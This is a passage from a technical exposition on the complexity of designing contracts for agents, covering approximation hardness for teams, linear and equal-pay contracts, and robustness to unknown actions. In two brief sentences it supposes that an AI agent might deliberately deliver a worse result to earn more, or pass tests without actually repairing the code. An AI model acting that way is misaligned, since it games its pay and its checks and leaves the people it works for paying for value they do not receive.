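To turn this into a contract problem, Ezra and colleagues let full coverage contribute half of the probability of success and add one action that contributes the other half by itself. For a small number β, the agent needs a share of at least 1 − β² to take any covering action and at least 1 − β³ to take the extra one. If k actions cover the whole list, the firm should offer 1 − β², which leaves it at least β²/2, because at 1 − β³ or more it would keep at most β³. If the actions overlap heavily, the agent takes very few of them at any share below 1 − β³, and the firm keeps less than 6β⁴. It should then offer 1 − β³, which leaves it at least β³/2. Offering the wrong share reduces the firm's profit by a factor that grows without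 limit as β shrinks, so an algorithm that guaranteed any constant fraction of the best possible profit would also solve the coverage problem.

The theorem holds even if the algorithm has a complete short description of f, so the obstacle is computation, not missing information. But the jobs in the proof produce very little surplus. To rule out a factor-of-10 approximation, β has to be 1/120. Every action then costs almost exactly what it adds, and the surplus is about 0.0035% of the job's value. The firm may lose nine tenths of its profit, but that loss is tiny relative to the value of the job. The proof doesn't show whether jobs with ordinary profit margins are equally hard to approximate.

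For XOS functions, Ezra and colleagues proved that no polynomial-time algorithm with value queries can guarantee a factor better than about √n, which is 10 for a job with 100 actions, again unless P = NP. The proof uses the problem of finding a large group of mutual friends, as in Fortnow's Facebook example. In a contract, the actions could be changes to a program, where some pairs of changes conflict and there is a bonus if the chosen changes include no conflicting pair.

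The proof adds a group of δ compatible changes, which leaves two shares to consider. At the lower share, the agent makes δ compatible changes, and at the higher share, it makes the largest compatible set. The higher share is worth paying only if that set is much larger than δ. An algorithm that finds contracts within a factor r could therefore be run with different values of δ to estimate the size of the largest compatible set within a factor of 4r². Unless P = NP, no fast algorithm can estimate that size within a factor much smaller than n, so no fast algorithm can find contracts within a factor much smaller than √n.

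### When the firm can predict the agent

In all three proofs, the firm chooses between two shares and cannot work out what the agent would do under them. The firm could find out with demand queries, but it would still need exponentially many of them to find the exact best contract for submodular f.

Dütting and colleagues prove this in *The Query Complexity of Contracts*. They first construct a job in which every critical value is equally good for the firm. The table shows the version with two actions, scaled so that the job is certain to succeed if the agent takes both. Action 1 costs about 0.19 and action 2 costs twice as much.

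| Share paid (α) | Actions taken | Probability of success | Firm keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 0.193 | 0.193 |
| 0.618 | 1 | 0.504 | 0.193 |
| 0.747 | 2 | 0.762 | 0.193 |
| 0.807 | 1 and 2 | 1.000 | 0.193 |

With n actions, each costing twice as much as the one before, all 2^n sets appear in such a table. Adding a very small bonus to one set's probability of success makes the share that induces that set the only best contract. A value query reveals the bonus only if it is for exactly that set. For a demand query at any prices, only on the order of n² sets are close enough to the best for the bonus to change the answer, so each query can test only that many of the 2^n candidates.

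A firm that never finds the special set loses almost nothing, because the bonus is tiny and every other contract in the table is equally good. In this job the firm could even pay nothing and come very close to the best result.

A firm that can predict the agent's behavior can always find a near-optimal contract. A higher share for the agent never lowers the probability of success, so the firm loses little by offering slightly more than the best share, α*. If the higher offer shrinks the firm's own share, 1 − α, by at most a fraction ε, the firm keeps at least 1 − ε of the most it could have kept. It therefore only has to try a series of offers in which 1 − α shrinks by a fraction ε each time. For ε = 10%, the series begins 0.1, 0.19, 0.271. In the original three-action example, the best share is 0.5 and the next share in the series is about 0.52, which leaves the firm 0.239 instead of 0.25.

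The main difficulty is knowing where to stop, since the best share may be extremely close to 1. Dütting and colleagues originally assumed that f and the costs have a limited number of binary digits, which keeps every useful critical value a minimum distance from 1. With 20 binary digits (about six decimal places), an error of 5% requires computing 271 best responses, regardless of the number of actions.

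*Multi-Agent Combinatorial Contracts* (2024) removed the dependence on digits. The best contract always leaves the principal at least 1/2^n of the maximum total surplus, which limits how close to 1 the algorithm must search for the agent's share. This gives an FPTAS for every monotone f (one that never falls when the agent adds an action). It uses on the order of n²/ε value and demand queries, or about 18,000 for thirty actions and an error of 5%. *One Action Too Many* (2025) extends the method to a firm whose budget caps the share it can pay.

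| Class of f | Maximum number of critical values | With value queries only | With demand queries as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | n | Exact | Exact |
| Gross substitutes | n(n + 1)/2 | Exact | Exact |
| Supermodular | n | Exact | Exact |
| Submodular | 2^n − 1 | No constant factor, unless P = NP | FPTAS, but exponentially many queries for the exact best |
| XOS | 2^n − 1 | No factor better than about √n, unless P = NP | FPTAS, but exponentially many queries for the exact best |

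The difference between the last two columns reflects how hard it is to predict the agent, and this difficulty accounts for every large loss in the single-agent theorems. A firm that can predict the agent can find a contract within 1% of the optimum in polynomial time, so choosing the contract is itself hard only if the firm insists on the exact optimum. With one agent, the second premise of the argument from hardness is true as stated, but it seriously constrains the firm only if the firm cannot find out how the agent would respond to a given share.

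A second example by Dütting and colleagues shows how much easier the problem can be with that information. In a version with thirty actions, each of the first fourteen the agent takes adds 1/15 to the probability of success and costs three quarters of that. A fifteenth adds only half as much, unless it completes one special set of fifteen, in which case it adds almost the full 1/15. There are about 155 million sets of fifteen, and a firm limited to value queries would have to test tens of millions of sets on average to learn whether a special one exists. With demand queries, the firm needs only two, one at a share of 3/4 and one slightly above. If the special set exists, paying the slightly higher share raises the firm's profit by about 7%, because the agent then finds and takes the set.

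All of these theorems assume that the agent finds its best response, even when that means solving an NP-hard problem. In the subset-sum job, the agent must work out which contributions total 1, which the firm could not do. A capable agent might therefore supply the missing predictions, as the section on computing power discusses. The problem may be easier for both sides if the agent can settle for a nearly optimal set of actions. For one special single-agent case, *An Algorithm-to-Contract Framework without Demand Queries* (2025) gives an FPTAS that computes both the share and a set of actions. The set gives the agent almost as much as its best response would, and the firm also loses at most a small fraction.

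## Hardness with a team of agents

With one agent, the firm's main difficulty was predicting which of many sets of actions the agent would choose. The basic team model removes that difficulty. Each agent either works or shirks, and the firm can get any team to work by offering each member a share equal to its cost divided by its marginal contribution, unless some member's work costs something and adds nothing. The firm still has to choose a team, and how hard that is depends largely on whether the share one agent needs changes with who else is on the team.

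### Agents whose shares are fixed

If f is additive, an agent contributes the same amount to every team and always needs the same share. Dütting and colleagues proved that finding the best team is still NP-hard. In their proof, scaled so that all the agents' contributions total 1, each agent's cost is the square of its contribution, so the share it needs equals its contribution. A team that contributes x in total needs shares that total x, which leaves the firm x(1 − x). This amount is highest when x is exactly one half.

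Suppose four agents contribute 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. The firm can hire the agents that contribute 0.1 and 0.4, which add up to half the total, and it keeps 0.25. With many agents and less simple numbers, the firm would have to work out whether some of the contributions add up to exactly half the total. This is the partition problem, which is NP-hard.

A firm loses little if its team's total contribution is not exactly one half. A total of 0.6 leaves the firm 0.24 instead of 0.25, and an error of δ in the total reduces its payoff by δ². An FPTAS (fully polynomial-time approximation scheme) exists for every additive f, not only this one. The firm rounds each contribution down to a multiple of a small unit. Then, for each possible total, it finds the team that reaches it with the smallest combined share. With thirty agents and an error of 5%, this takes about 18,000 totals and around 16 million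 simple steps, which a laptop can handle easily.

Feldman, Schlesinger and Shani (2026), in *Settling the Complexity Landscape of Multi-Agent Contracts with Binary Actions*, extended this approach to jobs in which some agents can be redundant. For example, each agent might build a data link between two of a company's systems, where a link adds nothing if other links already connect the two. The value of a set of links is the highest total weight of any subset with no redundant links. A function that assigns values this way is called a weighted matroid rank function. A matroid is a rule about which sets are free of redundancy, under which repeatedly picking the most valuable non-redundant item always gives the best such set.

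The firm never gains by hiring a redundant agent, and the contributions of the others add up, so each agent again needs a fixed share. The firm can cap the total share it pays, look for the most productive non-redundant team within the cap, and repeat this for a series of caps. This gives an EPTAS, which is between a PTAS and an FPTAS. Greater accuracy may multiply the running time by a very large factor, but it does not raise the exponent of n.

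If the agents fall into separate groups and only a fixed number from each group can contribute, the matroid is a partition matroid, and Feldman and colleagues give an FPTAS. They also prove that no FPTAS exists for matroids in general, even if the algorithm can make random choices and demand queries. The proof uses the same x(1 − x) as the partition proof. Because the firm can learn which agents are redundant only through queries, the result holds whether or not P equals NP.

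### Agents who can stand in for each other

When agents can take over each other's work, each agent no longer contributes a fixed share. In the OXS class, a job has several slots, each slot takes one agent, each agent fills one slot, and f is the value of the best assignment of agents to slots. OXS functions are a special case of gross substitutes.

Suppose a specialist checks payment code, which adds 0.3 to the probability of success. A generalist on the same team writes documentation, which adds 0.1, but could add 0.2 by checking the payment code instead. If the specialist stops working, the generalist switches to the payment code, and the probability of success falls by 0.3 + 0.1 − 0.2 = 0.2. Without the generalist, it would fall by 0.3. The generalist's presence therefore raises the share the specialist needs by half, from c/0.3 to c/0.2. In a larger team, one agent stopping work can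 set off a chain of such switches, so an agent's share can depend on colleagues it has no direct connection with.

Feldman and colleagues used this effect to prove that no PTAS exists for OXS functions, and hence none for gross substitutes, unless P = NP. In their construction, the firm wants every specialist and must pick one of two generalists for each of many posts. It should pick generalists who can stand in for as few specialists as possible. Doing this well is equivalent to Max-Cut, the problem of dividing a network's points into two groups so that as many links as possible run between the groups. The obstacle is purely computational, since even a firm with a complete list of what every agent could do in every slot would face it.

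The amounts at stake in the proof are very small. The firm keeps more than 99% of the job's value whichever generalists it picks, and if it picks them by coin toss, it loses at most 0.04% of that value on average.

Ultra functions are a larger class that includes gross substitutes but also allows some complements. A single agent's contract is still easy to find for these functions, but good contracts for teams are much harder. Feldman and colleagues proved that no algorithm with polynomially many value and demand queries can guarantee a 2^o(n) factor, where n is the number of agents and o(n) is anything that grows more slowly than n. The loss can therefore grow exponentially with the number of agents.

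Their construction has thirty agents. The first fifteen to work each add 1/64 to the probability of success, the sixteenth adds 1/2, and any further agent adds nothing. Work costs each agent 1/32. Teams of fewer than sixteen cost more than they produce, and in larger teams, removing any one agent doesn't change the probability of success. In a team of exactly sixteen, each agent is essential and needs 1/16 of the reward to be willing to work, so the firm has to give away the entire reward.

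The exception involves one special group of fifteen, which does slightly worse than other groups of that size. An agent who joins this group adds slightly more than 1/2 and needs slightly less than 1/16. The firm then keeps about 0.14% of the value of success. As in the earlier example with a special set of fifteen actions, the firm can find the special group through value queries only by querying exactly that group. A firm that does not find the group earns nothing, but it would have earned little by finding it.

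### Square-root prices

For submodular f, shares also depend on the rest of the team, but the firm can still guarantee itself a fixed fraction of the best possible result. To do so, it needs a team that is productive as a whole and whose members each make a large marginal contribution relative to their cost. These aims conflict because adding an agent reduces the others' marginal contributions.

Dütting and colleagues found a way to reconcile them. The firm gives each agent an artificial price proportional to the square root of its cost:

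p_i = √(c_i x)

Here x is a guess that depends on how much the best team achieves. Nobody pays these prices. The firm uses them only in a demand query, which returns the team with the highest f minus total price. In the version by Feldman and colleagues, the argument then runs as follows:

1. Each agent in the returned team contributes at least its price, since otherwise f minus prices would be higher without it.
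2. The share an agent needs is therefore at most c_i/p_i, which equals p_i/x.
3. When f is submodular, the marginal contributions of a team's members add up to at most f. The prices therefore also add up to at most f, and the shares to at most f/x.
4. The firm removes agents one by one until f is close to x/2. This never lowers the marginal contributions of those who remain. The shares now total at most about one half, and the firm keeps about x/4.

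The returned team must also achieve at least x/2 to begin with. In the best team, S*, each agent's cost is its share times its marginal contribution, and the shares total less than 1. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the square roots of these costs therefore add up to at most the square root of f(S*). If x is half of f(S*), the prices of S* total at most 0.71 f(S*), so the returned team achieves at least 0.29 f(S*), which is more than x/2. If no single agent matters much, the firm is thus guaranteed about an eighth of f(S*), and a better choice of x improves on this.

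Suppose a hundred agents look for the same fault. Each finds it independently with probability 1%, at a cost of 0.0001 of the job's value. With x = 0.5, each agent's price is about 0.0071. The 35th agent raises the probability of finding the fault by slightly more than this and the 36th by slightly less, so the demand query returns 35 agents. The firm removes six of them to bring f close to 0.25. The remaining 29 need shares that total 38%, and the firm keeps 0.1557 of the job's value. The best team has 30 agents and leaves the firm 0.1558.

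With identical agents, the firm could try every team size. The method is useful because it also works when agents differ in cost, skill and overlap. The firm doesn't know the right x, so it tries a series of guesses and keeps the best result. It also considers hiring each agent alone, in case one agent accounts for most of what the best team achieves.

### How good the guarantee can get

In the original analysis, the algorithm achieved a factor of 258 with value and demand queries, which guarantees the firm only about 0.4% of the best possible profit. With value queries alone, the factor was 642.7 because the algorithm had to replace each demand query with an approximation. Feldman and colleagues kept the square-root prices but also guessed the total share that the best team receives, which lowered the factors to 3.287 with both kinds of query and 6.128 with value queries alone.

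The concurrent paper *Transparency in Team Contracts* (Dütting, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an approximation factor of 2.311 with value queries alone. Its algorithm repeatedly prunes a team and refills it by adding agents greedily up to a fixed budget. Every round that misses the target raises f by a definite amount, which limits the number of rounds. A firm that uses this algorithm is guaranteed at least 43% of the best possible profit. The same guarantee applies to gross substitutes, because they are submodular.

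No algorithm can bring the factor arbitrarily close to 1. Dütting and colleagues proved this with a job in which a fifth of the agents are good. The team of all the good agents succeeds no more often than other teams of the same size, but its members have slightly larger marginal contributions and therefore need smaller shares. When the teams are large, the firm keeps about 0.79 with the good team and about 0.75 with a randomly chosen one. To get within a factor of 1.03 of the best, the firm has to identify many of the good agents. Only an exponentially small fraction of the possible queries would help, and in this job demand queries reveal no more than value queries do. The result does not rely on P ≠ NP.

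Assuming P ≠ NP, Ezra, Feldman and Schlesinger had earlier ruled out a factor of 1.42 for algorithms that use only value queries, so the best possible factor for such algorithms is between 1.42 and 2.311. In the worst case, a firm with limited computing time therefore loses at least about 30% of the maximum profit, but it can avoid losing more than 57%. This gives the argument's third premise some support, though far less than ruling out every constant factor would.

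### Beyond submodular functions

Square-root prices also work for XOS functions if the firm can use demand queries. Removing an agent can now lower the contributions of the others, so at each step Dütting and colleagues remove the agent whose contribution has shrunk most in proportion to its original size. They proved that at some point f is near the target and every remaining agent still contributes at least half of what it did at the start. The factor for XOS is still 258. With value queries alone, no algorithm can do better than a factor on the order of n^(1/6), which grows without bound but slowly: for a hundred agents, n^(1/6) is only about 2.2.

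For subadditive functions, even demand queries cannot give a constant-factor approximation to the best profit. Dütting and colleagues start from a job in which no team earns the firm more than a fixed limit. They then raise the value of one team of slightly more than half the agents, which makes it about √n times as profitable as any other. Each query can rule out only a small fraction of the teams it could be. The resulting f is within a constant factor of a submodular function, so a firm that is moderately wrong about f could lose the guarantee that submodularity provides.

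*Sources of Complexity in Multi-Agent Combinatorial Contracts* (Ezra, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) gives an algorithm with a matching guarantee on the order of √n. The algorithm tries hiring each agent alone. It also splits the agents into about √n groups and, for each group, considers a contract that pays every member the same share, roughly 1/(4√n). The result settles how the loss grows with team size. However, the guarantee includes a constant of 8,000, which makes the factor 80,000 for a hundred agents, so it is of almost no practical use to a real firm.

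The problem is harder still when the agents' work is complementary, meaning f is supermodular. Dütting and colleagues report that Deo-Campo Vuong and colleagues proved in 2024 that no fast algorithm can then guarantee any constant-factor approximation, even with both kinds of query, unless P = NP. Deo-Campo Vuong and colleagues also ruled out an additive FPTAS, a fast algorithm whose shortfall from the optimum can be made as small a fraction of the job's value as desired.

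### Two agents with many actions

An AI agent on a team chooses whether to work, but it also makes other hidden choices, such as which model to run. When each agent can take any combination of actions, an FPTAS still exists for additive f, and value and demand queries still give a constant-factor approximation for submodular f. Most of the hardness proofs for teams apply only as the number of agents grows, but many firms would hire only two or three. Ezra and colleagues found that the contract problem is hard even with two agents.

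Their analysis extends the idea of critical values. For any equilibrium, there is a lowest share for each agent at which that agent is still willing to play its part. Together these shares form a critical contract, and the best contract is always critical. To find it this way, the firm needs three things:

- a manageable number of critical contracts
- a way to find them
- a way to identify the best equilibrium under each one, since the same shares may support several

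Any one of these can be out of reach while the other two remain manageable.

For weighted matroid rank functions, the hard part is identifying the best equilibrium. With two agents, a simple formula gives a short list of shares that contains every critical contract. The hardness proof uses a network in which both agents can build links, and the best contract gives each agent a quarter of the value. If one agent connects a point to the network, the other has no reason to connect it again, so each way of dividing the points between them can be a separate equilibrium.

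The most valuable equilibrium corresponds to colouring each item in a list red or blue so that as many of the given triples as possible contain both colours. That problem has no polynomial-time approximation scheme (PTAS) unless P = NP. In this construction, however, the triples account for less than 0.4% of the firm's profit. If all the links have the same weight, both the best equilibrium and the exact best contract for a small team are easy to find.

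For gross substitutes, finding the critical contracts can be the obstacle. Raising a single agent's share never makes it less productive, but with two agents, paying one more can lead the other to drop some of its actions. Ezra and colleagues use this to build jobs in which the best equilibrium exists at only one exact pair of shares. Although the number of critical contracts grows only in proportion to the number of actions, and the firm can ask for a list of all the best equilibria under any contract it names, it still needs exponentially many queries to get within a factor of 64/63 of the best possible profit. A firm with fewer queries may lose about 1.6% of that profit. A later section discusses how fragile such constructions are.

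### Why complements allow no finite factor

With complements, the best equilibrium is easy to find. The firm starts by assuming that both agents take every action. It then removes any action that isn't worth its cost to the agent, given what the other agent is doing, and repeats this until nothing changes. The remaining actions include those of every other equilibrium, so no equilibrium is more productive. A later section discusses whether real agents would settle on this one.

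The obstacle is the number of critical contracts. With one agent and m actions there are at most m, but with two agents the number can grow exponentially in √m. Ezra and colleagues used this to prove that, unless P = NP, no fast deterministic algorithm can guarantee any finite approximation factor, even for two agents.

The proof starts from the subset-sum problem. Take the numbers 2, 3 and 4 and the target 7. For each number, agent 1 has an action that includes it in the sum, and agent 2 has an action that leaves it out. The two shares total slightly less than 1, and the firm decides how to divide them. In outline, with rewards in arbitrary units, the construction has four parts:

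1. *Choosing a subset.* Let τ run from 0 to 1 as the firm shifts pay from agent 2 to agent 1. In the lowest third of this range, agent 2 leaves out the number 2. In the highest third, agent 1 includes it, and in the middle third neither agent acts. Each outer third divides in the same way for the number 3, and each of the resulting outer thirds divides again for the number 4. The eight possible subsets therefore get eight separate intervals. The subset of 3 and 4, for example, gets the interval from 8/27 to 9/27.
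2. *Checking the sum.* Each agent has a checking action that costs 4.98. If the chosen numbers exceed the target by d, agent 2's check adds 10 + d and agent 1's adds 10 − d. To make both checks worthwhile, the shares must total at least 4.98/(10 + d) + 4.98/(10 − d). This is 0.996 if d is 0 and at least 1.006 if the sum is off by 1 or more in either direction. The firm can therefore afford both checks only if the sum is exactly right.
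3. *Rewarding a correct sum.* When both agents carry out their checks, it becomes worthwhile for them to take two further actions that together produce a very large reward.
4. *Removing all other profit.* The job has no value unless agent 1 takes one last action. This action costs more than everything the two agents could produce without the large reward.

Dividing the range into thirds for k numbers gives 2^k intervals but requires only on the order of k² actions, because earlier choices change how much later actions are worth. For the numbers 2, 3 and 4, the firm can make a profit by offering shares in the interval for 3 and 4. If no subset reaches the target, the firm can earn at most zero. An algorithm with any finite guarantee, even a factor of a trillion, would have to find a profitable contract whenever one exists, and would therefore solve the subset-sum problem.

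An approximation factor compares the firm's profit with the best possible profit, even when that best is small. If the firm instead measures its shortfall from the best profit as a share of the job's value, two agents with complementary actions are no longer a hard case. Ezra and colleagues give an additive FPTAS for any fixed number of agents, which works by trying a grid of shares. With complements, rounding both agents' shares up never makes the best equilibrium less productive. If the grid has steps of half a percentage point, the firm therefore loses at most 1% of the job's value and has only about 20,000 pairs of shares to try.

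If the best contract left the firm even 2% of the value, this search would find a profitable one, so the impossibility result must come from jobs in which the best contract leaves the firm almost nothing. But the number of grid points grows exponentially with the number of agents, so the search does not help a firm with a large team of complementary agents.

In the table below, "value" means that an algorithm uses value queries only, and "both" means value and demand queries. Numbers are approximation factors.

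| Class of f | Each agent chooses | Achievable | Ruled out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | Work or shirk | FPTAS (value) | Exact optimum, unless P = NP (both) |
| Partition matroid rank | Work or shirk | FPTAS (value) | Exact optimum, unless P = NP (both) |
| Weighted matroid rank | Work or shirk | EPTAS (value) | FPTAS (both) |
| Gross substitutes, including OXS | Work or shirk | 2.311 (value) | PTAS, unless P = NP (both) |
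| Submodular | Work or shirk | 2.311 (value) | 1.42, unless P = NP (value); about 1.03 (both) |
| XOS | Work or shirk | 258 (both); order of n (value) | PTAS (both); lower order than n^(1/6) (value) |
| Subadditive | Work or shirk | Order of √n (both); order of n (value) | Lower order than √n (both) |
| Ultra | Work or shirk | – | Any factor less than exponential in n (both) |
| Supermodular | Work or shirk | – | Any constant factor, unless P = NP (both) |
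| Additive | Many actions | FPTAS (value) | Exact optimum, unless P = NP (both) |
| Unweighted matroid rank | Many actions, two agents | Exact optimum (value) | – |
| Weighted matroid rank | Many actions, two agents | Constant factor (value) | PTAS, unless P = NP (both) |
| Gross substitutes | Many actions, two agents | Constant factor (value) | 64/63 (value, plus queries for the best equilibria) |
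| Submodular | Many actions | Constant factor (both) | PTAS (both) |
| Subadditive | Many actions | Order of √n (both) | Lower order than √n (both) |
| Supermodular | Many actions, two agents | Additive FPTAS (value) | Any finite factor, unless P = NP (both) |

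## Linear contracts, equal pay and other simple schemes

Considering only linear contracts, such as a fixed commission, does not make the principal's problem easier when a job either succeeds or fails, because the best contract for such a job is already a commission. The hardness theorems in the previous two sections are about finding the best linear contract, so they still apply.

A firm can avoid some of these difficulties by accepting a share that is good enough rather than the best one. With a single agent, a firm that considers only multiples of 0.05 loses at most 5% of the job's value, because rounding the best share up never makes success less likely. If the firm has a steady supply of similar jobs, it can try each of the twenty shares below 1 and count the successes, without predicting what the agent will do. This helps little in the hardest single-agent examples, where the firm's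 entire profit is far below 5% of the job's value. Large teams also have too many combinations of shares to try.

### Jobs with more than two results

A linear contract can earn the firm less than the best contract when a job has many possible results, or when even the worst result has some value. Suppose a marketing agent can reuse old material, which brings in 1 and costs the agent nothing, or write a new campaign, which brings in 3 and costs the agent 4/3. The best contract pays 4/3 for a result of 3 and nothing for a result of 1, so the firm keeps 5/3. A linear contract also pays the agent a share of the 1 it could bring in without effort, so the agent will write the new campaign only if its share is at least 2/3. The firm then keeps at most 1, which it could get by paying nothing.

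The numbers come from Dütting, Roughgarden and Talgam-Cohen (2018), in *Simple versus Optimal Contracts*, who also worked out how large the loss can get. If the agent picks one of n actions, the best contract can earn the firm up to n times as much as the best linear contract, but never more. In their 2026 introduction to contract theory, Dütting and colleagues describe the family of jobs that produces this loss. One version with three actions looks like this:

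| Action | Value produced | Cost to agent | Total surplus | Share needed | Firm keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 10 | 8.1 | 1.9 | 0.90 | 1 |
| 3 | 100 | 97.2 | 2.8 | 0.99 | 1 |

With a linear contract, the firm keeps at most 1, whichever action it induces. But if each action always produces the value shown, the firm can tell from the result what the agent did. It can then pay 97.2 for a result worth 100 and nothing for the others, keeping 2.8. Wider gaps between the values bring the ratio of what the firm keeps under the two contracts closer to 3.

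Losses this large require jobs with an extreme spread in value. Ten actions on the same pattern give a ratio of 9.1, but the best result is then worth a billion times as much as the worst. Dütting and colleagues also proved that the ratio grows only with the logarithm of the spread in expected values, or of the spread in costs, however many actions there are. This matters for agents that can combine actions, because n then counts sets of actions. Thirty actions form more than a billion sets, so a limit of n on the ratio is useless.

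In less extreme jobs, the loss from using a linear contract is moderate. The 2026 introduction gives an example of a job with results worth 0, 1 and 7. The best contract pays only for the top result and leaves the firm 3.5, while the best linear contract leaves it 3. Zuo (2026), in *Distributional Robustness of Linear Contracts*, calculates the loss when value and cost both grow as fixed powers of effort. If value grows with the square root of effort and cost with the square of effort, a linear contract earns the firm 79% of what it could earn by watching the work and reimbursing its cost.

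The best contract can also pay less for a better result, whereas a linear contract always pays more. *Simple versus Optimal Contracts* gives an example of a job with six possible results, worth between 1 and 5.2. The best contract pays about 3.93 for a result of 5, 2.04 for a result of 5.1 and nothing for 5.2. An agent that achieved 5.2 would therefore earn more by making its result slightly worse, which a salesperson could do by cancelling an order. An AI agent that controls what it delivers could do the same.

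Linear contracts are also much easier to learn by trial and error. Overpaying slightly with a linear contract never costs the firm much, but no such simple rule holds for other contracts. Zhu and colleagues proved in 2023, as Dütting and colleagues recount, that a firm learning the best linear contract can reduce its average loss per job in proportion to the cube root of the number of jobs, apart from logarithmic factors, so halving the loss takes about eight times as many jobs. With ten possible results and no restriction to linear contracts, the lower bound implies that halving the loss can take about 4,000 times as many jobs. That bound holds even if the firm faces the same agent every time, though it requires an agent with an enormous number of actions.

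### Jobs with too many results to list

Linear programming, the usual method for finding the best contract, needs one payment for each possible result. If an agent may sell any subset of a company's thirty products, a full contract would contain more than a billion payments. The job can still be described briefly by listing the profit on each product and the probability of selling it under each of the agent's strategies.

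Dütting, Roughgarden and Talgam-Cohen (2021) proved in *The Complexity of Contracts* that, unless P = NP, no fast algorithm can guarantee any constant fraction of the best profit for jobs like this. The agent here picks one strategy from a list, so the hardness comes entirely from the number of results. The best linear contract is easy to find because it depends only on each strategy's expected profit, which the firm can calculate by adding up the products one at a time. But in the worst case, using a linear contract costs the firm a factor of n in profit.

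That loss shrinks if the agent will take the action the firm recommends even when another would pay it slightly more. In the job with values of 1, 10 and 100, suppose the agent follows any recommendation that costs it no more than 1. At a share of 0.979, action 3 gives the agent 0.7 and action 2 gives it 1.69. Taking action 3 costs the agent only 0.99, so it follows the recommendation to do so, and the firm keeps 2.1 instead of 1.

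Dütting and colleagues proved that this works in general. For any fixed tolerance, a fast algorithm finds a linear contract that earns the firm at least a constant fraction of the maximum total surplus. They justify assuming that the agent tolerates a small loss partly with evidence that people often give their employers more effort than their pay alone would induce. But if the agent tolerates a loss of only about one three-millionth, with values scaled to lie between 0 and 1, guaranteeing more than 40% of the best profit remains NP-hard.

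### Protection against unknown actions

All these calculations assume that the firm knows every action open to its agent. This is a strong assumption for an AI service, which may switch to a newly released model or find a shortcut nobody expected. In 2015 the economist Gabriel Carroll proved that if a firm knows only some of the agent's actions and wants the highest guaranteed profit whatever the others are, no single contract does better than the best linear one.

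The guarantee follows from a short calculation. Suppose the agent receives a share α and takes an action, known or unknown, with expected value R and cost c.

1. The agent's payoff is αR − c. Since c cannot be negative, αR is at least as large as that payoff.
2. The principal keeps (1 − α)R, which equals (1 − α)/α times αR. It therefore keeps at least (1 − α)/α times the agent's payoff.
3. The agent could always take an action that the principal knows about, with value R₀ and cost c₀. Its payoff is therefore at least αR₀ − c₀.

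Together, these steps guarantee the principal at least

(1 − α)/α × (αR₀ − c₀)

The guarantee is highest when α is the square root of c₀/R₀, where it equals (√R₀ − √c₀)². If the principal knows several actions, it uses the one that gives the highest guarantee. The argument works because a linear contract links the principal's payoff to the agent's. Under other contracts, an unknown action might produce results that pay the agent well and leave the principal with little.

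Suppose the firm knows of one way to do the job, which produces 0.5 and costs the agent 0.1. If the firm were sure that the agent's only alternative was to do nothing, it would offer a share of 0.2 and keep 0.4. But at 0.2 the agent only breaks even, so it would switch to a free shortcut that produces almost nothing. A share of about 0.447 gives the firm the best guarantee. The known method then earns the agent about 0.124, so the agent will switch only to an action that produces at least 0.276, and the firm keeps at least 0.153. If no alternative turns up, the firm keeps 0.276, less than the 0.4 it would have kept with a share of 0.2.

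The firm needs almost no computation to get this guarantee. In the three-action software example from the first section, a firm that knew everything would do best with a share of 0.5 and keep 0.25. For a firm worried about unknown actions, the formula gives the set of actions 1 and 2 and a share of about 0.63. This guarantees the firm only 0.068, but it keeps 0.18 if there are no unknown actions. A firm with thirty possible actions could apply the formula to the few combinations it understands and ignore the other billion. It would be guaranteed a minimum profit, though that minimum could be far below the best it could get.

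The theorem also assumes that the principal receives the value it pays for. If a coding agent passes the tests without repairing the page, the firm pays a share of value it did not receive, and the guarantee fails.

A firm can improve on Carroll's guarantee by drawing the share at random. Kambhampati showed in 2023 that mixing two linear contracts helps slightly, and Peng and Tang (2024), in *Optimal Robust Contract Design*, found the best mixture. In the example above, their formula gives shares between 0 and about 0.56, with half of the draws below 0.34. The guarantee rises from 0.153 to about 0.219 on average. However, if the agent has no unknown actions, the firm also gets only 0.219 on average, less than the 0.276 from the fixed share. Randomising also helps only if the agent's options are fixed before the draw, because a provider that sees the share first could develop a shortcut to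 suit it and cancel the advantage.

*Simple versus Optimal Contracts* provides a different guarantee for linear contracts. If a firm knows each action's cost and average result but not how the results vary, no contract guarantees it more profit than the best linear one. Suppose results range from 0 to 100, and take any contract. Every action might produce only 0 or 100, in proportions that give the right average. The firm would then never make the payments for results in between, so it would earn just as much from a contract that follows a straight line between the payments for 0 and 100. The straight-line contract earns the firm the same amount however the results vary, because average pay depends only on the average result. The original contract earns that amount in the 0-or-100 case and may earn less in others, so its guarantee is no better. Removing any fixed payment for a result of 0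 makes the straight-line contract linear and can only help the firm.

Zuo extends this result to jobs with several measured outcomes. The firm then pays a separate rate for each, such as one rate per sale and another per new subscriber. In 2022, Dai and Toikka extended Carroll's approach to teams and also arrived at linear contracts. Zuo adds a reason why team members would want linear contracts. If the job produces nothing unless every agent works, and the agents know only the average outcomes, then a nonlinear contract for even one agent makes pay uncertain. The only equilibrium that holds however the outcomes vary is for nobody to work.

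These theorems help a firm choose the form of a contract and, when there is only one agent, that agent's share, but they don't help it choose a team.

### Equal pay

A firm might also simplify its contracts by giving every agent it pays the same share. Public pay scales often work this way, and a platform with a single commission rate would have the same effect. For additive f, the best equal-pay contract is easy to find, although finding the best unrestricted contract is NP-hard. The firm needs to consider only n shares, one for each agent's threshold. At each share, it ranks the willing agents by contribution and chooses how many to pay, starting from the top. With thirty agents, it compares at most 900 contracts.

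Feldman, Gal-Tzur and colleagues (2026), in *Equal-Pay Contracts*, measure the cost of this restriction with the price of equality, the ratio of the best profit with freely chosen shares to the best profit with equal shares. To show how this ratio grows, they use a job in which the second agent contributes half as much as the first and needs half the share, the third contributes a third as much and needs a third of the share, and so on. With a hundred agents, scaled so that the job is certain to succeed if everyone works, the first agent contributes about 0.193 and needs a share of about 0.096. Paying each agent exactly what it needs costs half the value, so the firm keeps 0.50. With equal pay, the firm does best by hiring only the first three agents at 0.096 each, and keeps about 0.25.

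The ratio in this example is 2 for a hundred agents and only about 3.7 for a million. Feldman and colleagues proved that for XOS functions, which include all submodular ones, the price of equality is at most on the order of ln n / ln ln n, even if each agent has many actions. Their proof starts from the best unrestricted contract and sorts most of its agents into groups with similar shares. There are on the order of ln n / ln ln n groups, so at least one produces a reasonable fraction of the total value, and the firm can pay that group equally.

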